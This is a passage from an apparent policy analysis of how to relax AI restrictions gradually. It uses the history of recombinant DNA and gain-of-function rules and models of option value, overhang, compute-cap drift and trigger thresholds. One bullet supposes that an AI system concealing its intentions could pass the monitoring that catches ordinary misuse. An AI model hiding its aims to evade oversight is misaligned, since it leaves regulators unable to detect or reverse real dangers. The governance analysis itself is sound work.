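Within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision, but they contained no procedure for it. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, writes that they were "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science advanced. He also regretted that the molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted more experts on infection, who would have known how unlikely the laboratory strain K-12 of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic.

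Those experts supplied the main evidence for the first relaxation. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, they agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH still took 18 months, two rounds of public comment and two hearings to issue the revised rules.

| Date | What NIH loosened | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments; the least hazardous classes exempt | Falmouth workshop; further meetings on viruses and plant pathogens |
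| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments; notice to a local committee often enough | The evidence on K-12, now including tests on animals |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for further host organisms; less paperwork | The same approach applied beyond K-12 |
| July 1981 | Most K-12 research exempt | A request from local biosafety committees |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, with fewer prior approvals | A proposal to make all the rules voluntary, which the committee cut back |

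Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, ran the most direct test. Under the strictest containment, they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and exposed mice to the result. This was one of the two types of experiment that the 1974 letter had asked everyone to defer. Opponents sued to stop the study and lost in March 1978. The study's findings, published in 1979, were reassuring. Live bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Some of the cloned material could, but far less readily than the virus itself.

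The guidelines let a few researchers do the experiment suspected of being dangerous in a facility built for it, so they did not block the research needed to relax them. The permits for safety experiments in the MIRI draft could serve the same purpose, although a capable AI system is harder to contain than a mouse in a sealed cabinet.

About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so evidence about one strain of bacterium was enough to relax the rules for most of the field. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that in April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed going further by turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group disagreed, and in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions that received NIH funding. Cloning genes for the most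 potent toxins still needed NIH approval.

From 1978 anyone could propose a change to the rules. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee discussed it in public and voted, and the director decided. Under this procedure NIH amended the rules about every three months. The committee also grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Building the procedure had been the slow part of the wind-down, and an AI agreement that doesn't include one from the start may lose years in the same way.

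### How the committee outlived its rules

With K-12 exempt, the advisory committee had lost most of its original work, and it moved on to experiments that nobody had been ready for in 1976. *Watch on human experiments* (1984) reports that the committee would review any proposal to put recombinant DNA into people or release altered organisms into the environment. In 1990 the committee approved the first gene therapy trial. In July 1996 the NIH director proposed abolishing it, since the Food and Drug Administration already had legal authority to approve such trials. According to the Federal Register (1996), NIH decided that November to keep the committee, with 15 members, but without the power to approve individual experiments.

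This was partly a ratchet in Higgs's sense, but the strict rules on ordinary laboratory work had gone. The group of experts that remained could take up a new danger without anyone having to create a new body.

The guidelines lasted even longer. The 1978 revision provided for eliminating them once they were no longer needed, but they were still in force in August 2026. That month, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and set lighter rules for low-risk research.

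### The influenza pause of 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. A US advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details, then reversed itself in March 2012, and both papers appeared that year.

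On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in work that might make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals, which ended up lasting a year. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments review their rules. In January 2013 they declared that these aims had been met in enough countries for work to resume there. Scientists with American funding had to wait until February, when the US government published criteria for such projects. The pause had produced guidance on laboratory safety, but no new finding about how dangerous the viruses were.

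### The funding pause and the reviews that followed

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a run of accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were potentially exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in an NIH storage room. That October the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals (known as gain-of-function research), and asked researchers to pause work already funded.

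The pause affected 21 NIH projects. NIH exempted 10 of them, leaving eight on influenza and three on MERS still paused. Some exemptions corrected for a definition of risky research that was too wide. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so researchers adapt the virus to mice to test treatments, and this counted as making it more dangerous to a mammal. NIH had to make such corrections one project at a time because it had no lower-risk category for these projects.

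The government commissioned a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, but nobody could measure the central quantity, the chance that an enhanced virus would escape and start a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby estimated that chance at 0.01% to 0.1% for each year a laboratory did such work. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would cause onward transmission less than once in 33 billion years. Even the low end of the first estimate is more than three million times higher than Fouchier's. Rowe and Martin could settle much of their question with mice, but no ethical experiment could show whether an enhanced flu virus spreads between people.

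NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, the same day the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing projects likely to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Under the framework, a panel would weigh each project's risks and benefits. In 2018 the panel approved projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier. The department did not announce the approvals, and the public learned of them from *Science* magazine in February 2019.

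By early 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Lipsitch and Inglesby criticised the secrecy, since outsiders could see neither the reviewers' names nor their reasoning. The panel saw only the projects that funding agencies referred to it. Other virologists took the low number as evidence that little research was truly dangerous, and Scientists for Science had argued in 2014 that existing laboratory rules were enough. Outsiders could not tell whether few projects were dangerous or the agencies referred too few, because they did not know how many the agencies had considered and not referred.

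A trigger for halting research can fail if it depends on the researchers themselves, who have the most reason not to use it. During the pause, for example, NIH let the EcoHealth Alliance continue work on hybrid bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, on condition that it stop and notify the agency if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said that the viruses in the study were too different from the one behind COVID-19 to have become it.

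### The order of May 2025

The pandemic made this research a political issue, because some people believe the virus came from a laboratory. After long debate, the Biden administration adopted a broader review policy in 2024. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research and write a stricter policy within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* points out that the order's list of risky results resembled those in earlier policies. The White House missed the deadline (Reason, 2025) and published the policy more than ten months late.

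In that policy, dated 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for research that could seriously harm society through any of seven results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. If a project only might have such a result, a single independent body must first conclude that it falls outside the ban, normally within 90 days. Scientists must declare in writing whether their work is covered, and the body may audit up to 25% of the negative declarations. This fixes a weakness in the 2017 framework. The government must review the policy at least every four years but set no condition for lifting the ban.

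NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The projects remained suspended in July 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will end once the agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. The body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November, although another passage allows until mid-January 2027. It is unclear whether the agencies met either of the earlier dates.

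This condition for relaxation depends only on whether officials have finished their own work. If an agency is late, suspensions of harmless and dangerous projects are prolonged equally. The government could have released the clearest cases first, as NIH did with E. coli K-12.

Critics disagree about the new policy as they did about the old one. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to deter research on infectious disease in general. A critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) considers the existing safeguards sufficient and asks what gap another committee would fill. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, told 虎嗅网 that the policy could prove too loose or too strict because its wording is so uncertain.

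### Why one set of rules loosened and the other tightened again

The recombinant DNA rules sorted experiments into categories that NIH could revise one at a time as evidence came in. When the K-12 strain of E. coli proved harmless, NIH could loosen the restrictions on it without deciding anything about toxin genes. The 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus and one broad type of result, and it ended without a finding that the work was safer than feared. The original dispute therefore stayed open, and a president who took the other side could reverse the decision without having to overturn contrary evidence. Politics after COVID-19 also explains much of the reversal, and better categories might not have prevented it.

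Risk categories would also allow partial relaxation for AI, but only if regulators can learn something about a whole category by testing one member. Laboratories using E. coli K-12 all had much the same bacterium, but two AI models trained with the same amount of computation can behave very differently, so compute alone would be a weaker basis for a category. Narrow systems built for a fixed purpose, such as predicting the weather, may be better candidates for early relaxation.

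Years without an accident could not show which rules were needed, just as a year without terrorist attacks does not show whether special powers were needed. Talbot noted in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones in ten years without any demonstrated hazard, but the rules had been in force for most of that time. NIH could exempt K-12 from its rules because it had separate evidence about the bacterium. It had no comparable evidence that the rules on potent toxin genes were unnecessary, and it kept them, although those genes had caused no accidents either.

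## Which relaxations of AI restrictions cannot be undone?

A government that lets a developer publish a model's weights cannot undo that decision, because anyone can download a copy and keep it. It can still close a hosted chatbot after allowing it to reopen, just as NIH could have restored its old rules for later experiments after exempting most research on *E. coli* K-12 in 1981. Before relaxing a restriction, a government therefore needs to know both how dangerous the relaxation might be and whether it could still act after discovering a mistake.

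### What can a government take back?

| What the government permits | How far it can reverse this | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the developer's own computers | Almost fully | Users keep the answers they received |
| Training of a stronger model in an inspected facility | Partly | Thieves may have copied the weights |
| Reliance on AI in schools, hospitals or companies | At a cost that grows with time | People have given up older skills and systems |
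| Movement of researchers and inspectors to other jobs | Slowly | Replacements need recruiting and training |
| Sale of chips to owners outside monitored sites | Only for the chips it can find | Owners can hide or resell them |
| Publication of training methods | Not at all | Readers already know them |
| Publication of weights | Not at all | Copies circulate beyond anyone's control |

If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can patch it or shut it down, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August 2025. People were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), and anyone who has the weights can easily disable the model's built-in safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such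 releases one-directional, since a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are public. The developer also can't monitor how people use the copies (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026), so it may not learn of a danger until harm has occurred.

Permission to train a stronger model is not fully reversible, even if the government never allows the model's release, because someone could steal it. As with a published model, the developer could then delete its own copies but not those held by others.

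A rival may not need the weights if it can read how to train a similar model. In Gan's scenario of two competing countries, the weaker one initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas spreading from the leader. Halving that spread lengthens its time to catch up with a paused leader from 12 months to 14.9. Chips matter at least as much. If the weaker country has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Letting chips spread can therefore make other relaxations harder to reverse.

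Economic dependence is different because a government can still restore restrictions, though doing so is disruptive. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which some industries that adopt a new technology cannot abandon it after a disaster. It suggests that schools may find it impossible to stop using language models even once it is clear that the models harm learning. "Impossible" seems too strong, since a school system could ban them, but it would have to rewrite courses and retrain teachers. Similarly, a government that lets its inspectors leave for AI companies can hire others, though perhaps not in time.

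### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a decision-maker should sometimes postpone an irreversible choice even when its expected benefits exceed its costs. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a piece of land that its owner can develop now or later. Nobody can undo the development, and the owner will learn next year whether the land is worth more developed or wild. If B₀ is next year's benefit from wild land and B₁ the benefit from developed land, then

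option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what the owner can expect by learning first and then choosing. The second is what the owner can expect by choosing in advance. The difference is never negative, but it is zero if the new information could not change the choice. The OECD uses the older name, quasi-option value, for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

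Suppose that relaxing an AI restriction brings benefits worth 20 units, and that there is a 5% chance that the danger it guards against is real. If it is, the loss is 10 when the government reverses the relaxation in time and 1,000 when it does not. With a probability r of timely reversal,

expected loss = 0.05 × [10r + 1,000(1 − r)]

| Chance of timely reversal | Expected loss | Expected result of relaxing now |
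|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.45 | Gain of 14.55 |
| About 61% | 20 | Neither gain nor loss |
| 50% | 25.25 | Loss of 5.25 |
| None | 50 | Loss of 30 |

The relaxation, its benefits and the chance of danger are the same in every row, and only the government's ability to reverse the relaxation changes. With a 90% chance of timely reversal, relaxing is worthwhile as long as the probability that the danger is real is below about 18%, but that limit falls to 2% if there is no chance of reversal.

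Suppose the government could wait for a test that shows for certain whether the danger is real. It would then relax only in the 95% of cases that are safe, for an expected gain of 19. If it could not reverse a relaxation at all, its best choice without the test would be to keep the restriction and gain nothing, so the option value is 19. If waiting loses a quarter of the benefits, the expected gain from waiting falls to 14.25. That is slightly worse than relaxing now with a 90% chance of reversal (14.55), but much better than relaxing now with a 50% chance. The government should therefore loosen the restriction with the 90% chance of reversal today and wait for the test before loosening the one with the 50% chance.

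A government learns nothing by waiting if only real use can reveal the danger. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) studies this case over two periods. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period but causes damage of 4 if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A government that learned nothing would adopt the technology if the chance of harm was below 25%. If it learns through use and can withdraw the technology, it should adopt if the chance is below about 39%. (The 39% figure follows from the payoffs in Gans's draft, but the formula printed there has a sign reversed and would give 61%.) If it learns through use but cannot withdraw the technology, it should adopt fully at once only if the chance is below about 15%. Learning from use therefore justifies moving faster with reversible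 permissions and more slowly with irreversible ones. Gans has in mind harms such as misinformation and lost jobs. After a one-time catastrophe, there would be no second period in which to use what was learned.

The worked example leaves out several things that would matter in practice:

- The chance of timely reversal has to apply to cases where the danger is real, and those may be the hardest to notice. An AI system that conceals its intentions could pass the monitoring that catches ordinary misuse.
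- A loss of 1,000 may be far too small for human extinction. At 10,000, relaxing with a 90% chance of reversal has an expected loss of 50.45 and no longer pays.
- Governments will sometimes reverse a safe relaxation because of a false alarm, which costs part of the 20 units.
- One relaxation can change the odds for the next, as when chips spread.
- The people who receive the benefits may not be the people who bear the risk.

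The choice in the example is also all or nothing. The argument for delay holds in fewer cases when a government can relax a restriction by any amount, because a small relaxation may provide information at little risk.

### Does capability jump when a restriction ends?

Waiting may also make the eventual relaxation more dangerous because of overhang. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, gives the basic argument. A six-month pause on the largest models would slow progress in algorithms slightly and in chips not at all, so capability would jump when the pause ended. Gradual progress seems safer because researchers can find faults in relatively simple systems before they face stronger ones.

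The part about algorithms has some support. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and calculates how many of them researchers could have developed under a compute cap. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

There is much less historical evidence for the jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search of a 135-entry database and 21 case studies, several hundred graphs in all, for technologies that stopped improving because of an outside event while their main input kept improving, and that then caught up quickly. The closest match was the land speed record, which rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other purposes. Engines kept improving, and in 1963 a jet-powered car began two years of very fast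 progress. But the record did not quite return to its earlier trend, and then it stalled again.

Fibre-optic cables had a pause and a catch-up too, but a technical difficulty caused the pause. Alcohol prohibition in the United States would be a good test, but *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no usable data on production costs before and after it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy suggested the US Navy between the world wars as another possible case. The author replied that no other great power's navy followed the pattern, and that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation.

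AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors lose interest, and skilled people change careers and return slowly. A ban can also reduce demand for the input, so that the input improves more slowly. Some of these reasons would apply only weakly to AI. Under a cap that restricts only training, companies would keep buying chips to run existing models for customers, so demand for chips could remain strong. Plan A would deliberately increase the stock of compute a hundredfold in a few years. The search is good evidence against assuming that every pause ends in a jump, but it provides little evidence about a pause during which the main input grows that fast.

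Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a jump would be harmful if it did happen. He models one developer during the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that surpasses the top human experts. At full speed, his scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance by 4.7 percentage points, even under the least favourable assumption for a pause, that nobody learns anything about safety during it. The risk falls because the developer resumes with more compute and so spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels of capability. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the model already in use during the pause is itself too dangerous.

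This result depends on the term in Gan's hazard equation that makes the danger of moving to stronger models proportional to speed, so that going twice as fast for half as long carries the same total risk. If doubling the speed more than doubles the danger, the catch-up could make the pause harmful, as he acknowledges. Nobody has measured how the danger changes with speed, but this seems the more likely case for any system that depends on human inspectors, because doubling the number of chips does not let them examine models twice as fast.

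A government can reduce any jump by lifting the restriction gradually. Gan illustrates this with a scenario in which compute doubles every six months and, at full speed, half of it goes to research that makes models more capable. After a one-year pause, a developer has four times as much compute, so it can follow its original path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. After two years, it needs only one thirty-second. A government could therefore prevent a jump by limiting the share of compute that goes to capability research when the pause ends. The rest could go to safety research or to customers.

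Better algorithms would require a tighter limit. If algorithms became three times as efficient during a one-year pause, and this had the same effect as tripling compute, the share would have to fall to about 4%. Inspectors would also need to tell capability research from safety research, which is hard when the two use the same models and chips.

Gradual lifting does not help if a pause collapses. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, expected countries outside the pause to catch up, which would create pressure to lift it quickly. She also expected the decision to become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research. A government that means to lift a restriction slowly should therefore start with the most reversible steps while it still has time.

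### The order in which to lift limits

A permission is safe to grant early if the authority would notice a problem and could then act on it. Both conditions are necessary. If monitors notice 95% of real dangers in time, and withdrawal works in 95% of those cases, the chance of timely reversal is about 90%. If they notice only half, the chance is at most 50%, even when the developer can shut the model down instantly. In the worked example, the relaxation is worthwhile at 90% but not at 50%.

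Acemoglu and Lensman reach a compatible result for the use of AI across an economy. In their model, the expected loss from adopting a technology in an industry is proportional to the chance that the industry cannot abandon it later. Among uses with similar benefits and damages, the easiest to reverse should therefore come first. They also find that it may be best to prohibit the technology in the industries where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen.

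For a broad set of AI restrictions, this suggests the following order:

1. Named organisations may use existing models that developers host and monitor.
2. The public may use those models on the same terms.
3. Developers may train stronger models in inspected facilities, at first only for safety tests.
4. Named organisations, and later the public, may use the stronger models, still hosted by the developer.
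5. More chips may leave monitored sites, and researchers may publish methods for training still stronger models.
6. Developers may publish the weights of the stronger models.

The third step is riskier than the second because it creates weights that someone could steal. It comes before wider use of stronger models because inspectors need to study those models first. Within the second and fourth steps, uses that keep a working alternative available should be allowed before uses that replace it. A hospital that keeps its old procedures ready can manage without a model for a week, but one that has dismissed the staff who knew those procedures may persuade the government not to cut off access.

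If an authority permits hosted use while training is still limited, the income from hosted models pays for more chips, which add to the computing power that could go into training once the limits are lifted. The authority should therefore track the total stock of chips, and may have to limit its growth or the share used for capability research.

### Does this order favour the largest companies?

Allowing developers to publish model weights only in the last stage gives an advantage to companies that can afford to host models for millions of customers. Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate, considers the concentration of power the biggest threat from AI. He opposes rules that would concentrate power in a few supposedly safer corporations, and prefers rules that help small laboratories catch up. Open models also have uses for which hosted models are poorly suited. The *International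 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that open models make research and innovation easier, and the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

Releasing a model's weights matters less when equally capable weights are already public. The *International AI Safety Report* describes judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other technologies. Marginal risk can be hard to judge, as it was for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's frontier closed models, but other open models available at the time performed comparably.

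Governments could let developers publish weights at any stage for models below the level already available, and apply the sixth step only to models that go beyond it. They should hold this baseline fixed for at least a year, because if each release became the baseline for the next, small increases could add up to a large one that nobody approved. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered open release based on demonstrated safety and the circumstances of use, which could fit this arrangement.

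Governments can also make the early steps less exclusive by offering hosted permissions to any developer that meets the security standard and letting independent researchers examine closed weights in inspected facilities. A small laboratory could rent space in such a facility instead of building its own. These measures do not give people the independence of running a model on their own computers.

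Pope's objection also exposes a gap in the classification. If a few companies spend five years as the only lawful suppliers of advanced AI, customers will depend on them, and the companies will have money and political influence to defend their position. A government may find this concentration of power nearly as hard to reverse as a release of weights. For models that could help someone kill very large numbers of people, publication should still come last, because competition authorities can break up a company but nobody can recall published weights. For weaker models, concentration may well be more dangerous than release, and governments should not block publication merely because it is irreversible.

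## How large should each step be, how long should it last, and what should reverse it?

Suppose a group of states caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and plans to raise the cap 500-fold, to 5 × 10²⁶. That is a few times the size of today's largest runs, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts at probably more than 10²⁶. If each step multiplies the cap by about 3.2, so that two steps raise it tenfold, the states need six steps, the last smaller than the others. At six months per stage, they finish after three years.

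This plan is less cautious than it looks. It raises the cap tenfold every year, whereas the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 without a cap, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. For the cap to rise no faster than that, each stage would have to last at least 8.6 months. The plan's defenders could reply that the early steps only allow training runs as large as those developers have already completed, but the strength of that defence depends on how much training methods improve in the meantime.

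### Why a fixed cap loosens by itself

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP next year will achieve what a run of 3 × 10²⁴ does today, so a cap left at 10²⁴ will loosen by almost a full step in a year. To hold the permitted capability constant, a government would have to cut the cap to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 3.7 × 10²² after three.

In the six-step plan, this drift adds to the steps. The last two columns give the compute that today's methods would need to match a model trained at each cap.

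| Month | Cap (FLOP) | If efficiency triples yearly | If it grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 12 | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| 18 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| 24 | 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ |
| 30 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.9 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ |
| 36 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁹ |

The second or third step therefore takes the states beyond what is familiar. By month 36 they think they have loosened the cap 500-fold, but they have effectively loosened it 13,500-fold, or 500,000-fold under the faster assumption.

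Nobody knows which column is more accurate. The *International AI Safety Report* cites twofold to sixfold annual gains. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold, based on the falling price of running open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources, all of which have the compute needed for a given result halving every six to eight months.

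Wider surveys show much less agreement. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the error bars on published estimates run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The article gives a best guess of ten times, with an 80% interval from two to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives its 60× figure for developers reaching a level of capability that somebody else has already reached. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) comes closest to measuring what a fixed cap would permit, because it estimates how much capability rises each year at a constant training budget. The estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 points on the paper's own scale, with a median of about 0.4.

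The choice of estimate can change even the direction in which the states should move the cap:

| Efficiency gain per year | Cap that holds capability constant after one year | Time for drift to equal one 3.2-fold step | Change in the cap every six months that loosens by one real step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 × 10²³ | 20 months | Raise 2.2 times |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²³ | 12.6 months | Raise 1.8 times |
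| 6× | 1.7 × 10²³ | 7.7 months | Raise 1.3 times |
| 10× | 10²³ | 6 months | None |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10²² | 3.4 months | Cut to about 40% |

States that want to relax at the planned speed should leave the number unchanged if the yearly gain is tenfold, but keep cutting it while they relax if the gain is 60-fold.

Progress under a cap may be slower than these estimates suggest. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of what looks like progress from new ideas is therefore the growing benefit of one old idea as training runs get larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the measured gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. A cap that stops runs from growing would stop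 this part of the drift too. However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the result to a realistic cap means extrapolating across several orders of magnitude.

Other evidence points towards faster drift. Under a cap, developers can train small models on the output of existing larger ones, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capability for 3% of the compute. The usual accounting ignores the teacher's compute, so a treaty that copied it would let a developer do most of the work with an older, larger model. The drafters should at least count the compute used to generate the training data.

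AI systems are also speeding up the research itself. METR spent almost three months examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI and none to faster growth in compute. A training cap would not stop developers from using existing models to speed up research.

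In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulates whether such a loop could keep accelerating with no additional compute or researchers, and it does in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading that figure as a probability, and his model leaves out the limits on training compute that a cap would impose. Still, the drafters of a cap should not assume that drift will continue at last year's rate.

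The best response is to stop fixing six numbers in advance. The states could instead agree on the largest real increase they will allow per stage, and measure efficiency gains before each decision. Inspectors would keep a reference model from the previous stage and measure how much compute the newest methods need to match it. If 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP now does what 10²⁴ FLOP did six months ago, efficiency is tripling yearly. Developers would have to show inspectors their best methods, which they will resist.

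Drift also limits how long a compute cap can work. Barnett points out that better methods eventually make dangerous training possible on clusters too small to monitor, and that controlling compute fails altogether if a single consumer graphics card is enough. If training efficiency improves tenfold each year, the cap that holds capability constant falls within two years to 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which monitoring begins in the MIRI draft. A slow wind-down therefore depends on the research limits as much as on the cap.

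### Choosing the size of a step and the length of a stage

A step should be small enough for society to survive a mistake, but large enough for evaluators to see its effect. The most widely used measure of what AI agents can do is METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. By Tadepalli's figures, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with 46% of the growth coming from better software and the rest from more compute. If compute was growing fivefold a year over that period, a 3.2-fold increase in compute would roughly double the time horizon even without better software (the multiple is 1.5 to 2.6 across his range for the software share). A tenfold increase would more than quadruple it.

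Very small steps are less useful than they seem, because evaluators might not detect the difference between one step and the next. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). At the recent rate of growth, that interval covers about 16 months of progress. Doubling the cap nine times, instead of raising it in six larger steps, would make each decision safer but leave the states with hardly any evidence for the next one. The data don't single out a factor of 3.2, but it is a reasonable compromise while the measurements are this poor. Better tests would justify smaller steps.

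England could set its steps five weeks apart because the effects of each appeared in infection data within about four weeks. AI has no equivalent interval, and the training run may be the shortest part of the wait. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the data centre could complete even a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. Preparing the data, refining the model and outside scrutiny each take longer. METR's work at Anthropic took 12 weeks, from its start on 12 August to publication on 5 November, with the company's cooperation. If developers need two months to produce a model and evaluators need three to assess it, a six-month stage leaves one month to learn what happens when people use it.

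Each stage should therefore be timed from when the first model near the new limit is finished. From the third step, when the permitted models go beyond past experience, a stage should last at least a year. With six months for each earlier stage, the plan would take four and a half years. Longer stages also allow more drift, so they are more cautious only if the states lower the cap to compensate. Waiting also adds to overhang if chips keep accumulating.

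### Two thresholds and the cost of delay

A two-threshold rule tightens restrictions when a danger indicator reaches one level and loosens them only when it falls to a lower one. With a single level, an indicator that hovered around it would make developers stop and restart every few weeks. Germany's Covid emergency brake used a single level but avoided such frequent switching by setting different waiting times for tightening and loosening.

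The upper threshold must lie below the real danger, because restrictions take time to work. Let M be the highest value the states can tolerate and T the number of months in which the indicator doubles. Let D be the delay in months from the moment the indicator passes the threshold until a restriction takes effect, including detection, decision and enforcement. During the delay the indicator grows by a factor of 2^(D/T), so the trigger level L must satisfy

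L ≤ M × 2^(−D/T)

If D and T are both four months, the trigger must be no higher than half the tolerable maximum. If the states wait until the indicator reaches the maximum, it will be at twice that level before anything happens.

Four months is a plausible value for both. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days over its whole series, which goes back to GPT-2, and 131 days, or a little over four months, since 2023. METR's 12 weeks at Anthropic would take up most of the four-month delay before any government had met to discuss the result.

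| Doubling time of the indicator | Trigger if the delay is 1 month | 4 months | 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 90% of maximum | 65% | 18% |
| 4 months | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| 2 months | 71% | 25% | 0.4% |

The bottom row shows what the states would face if general progress doubled in speed, as it seems to have at Anthropic. The last column assumes a body that meets once a year and needs four months to act, so its response could come 16 months late if the crossing happens just after a meeting. A trigger at 6% of the maximum would go off almost at once, and one at 0.4% is useless. Shortening the delay is much more practical than setting the trigger that low. Enforcement should also cover runs already under way.

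The lower threshold has to leave room for the next step. If a step doubles the indicator, states that loosen at more than half the trigger level will exceed the trigger. If the trigger is half the maximum they can tolerate, they should loosen at no more than a quarter of that maximum, and lower still to allow for measurement error. For example, if they can tolerate models with a time horizon of 40 hours, the trigger is 20 hours, and the cap can rise only while the best models are at or below 10 hours.

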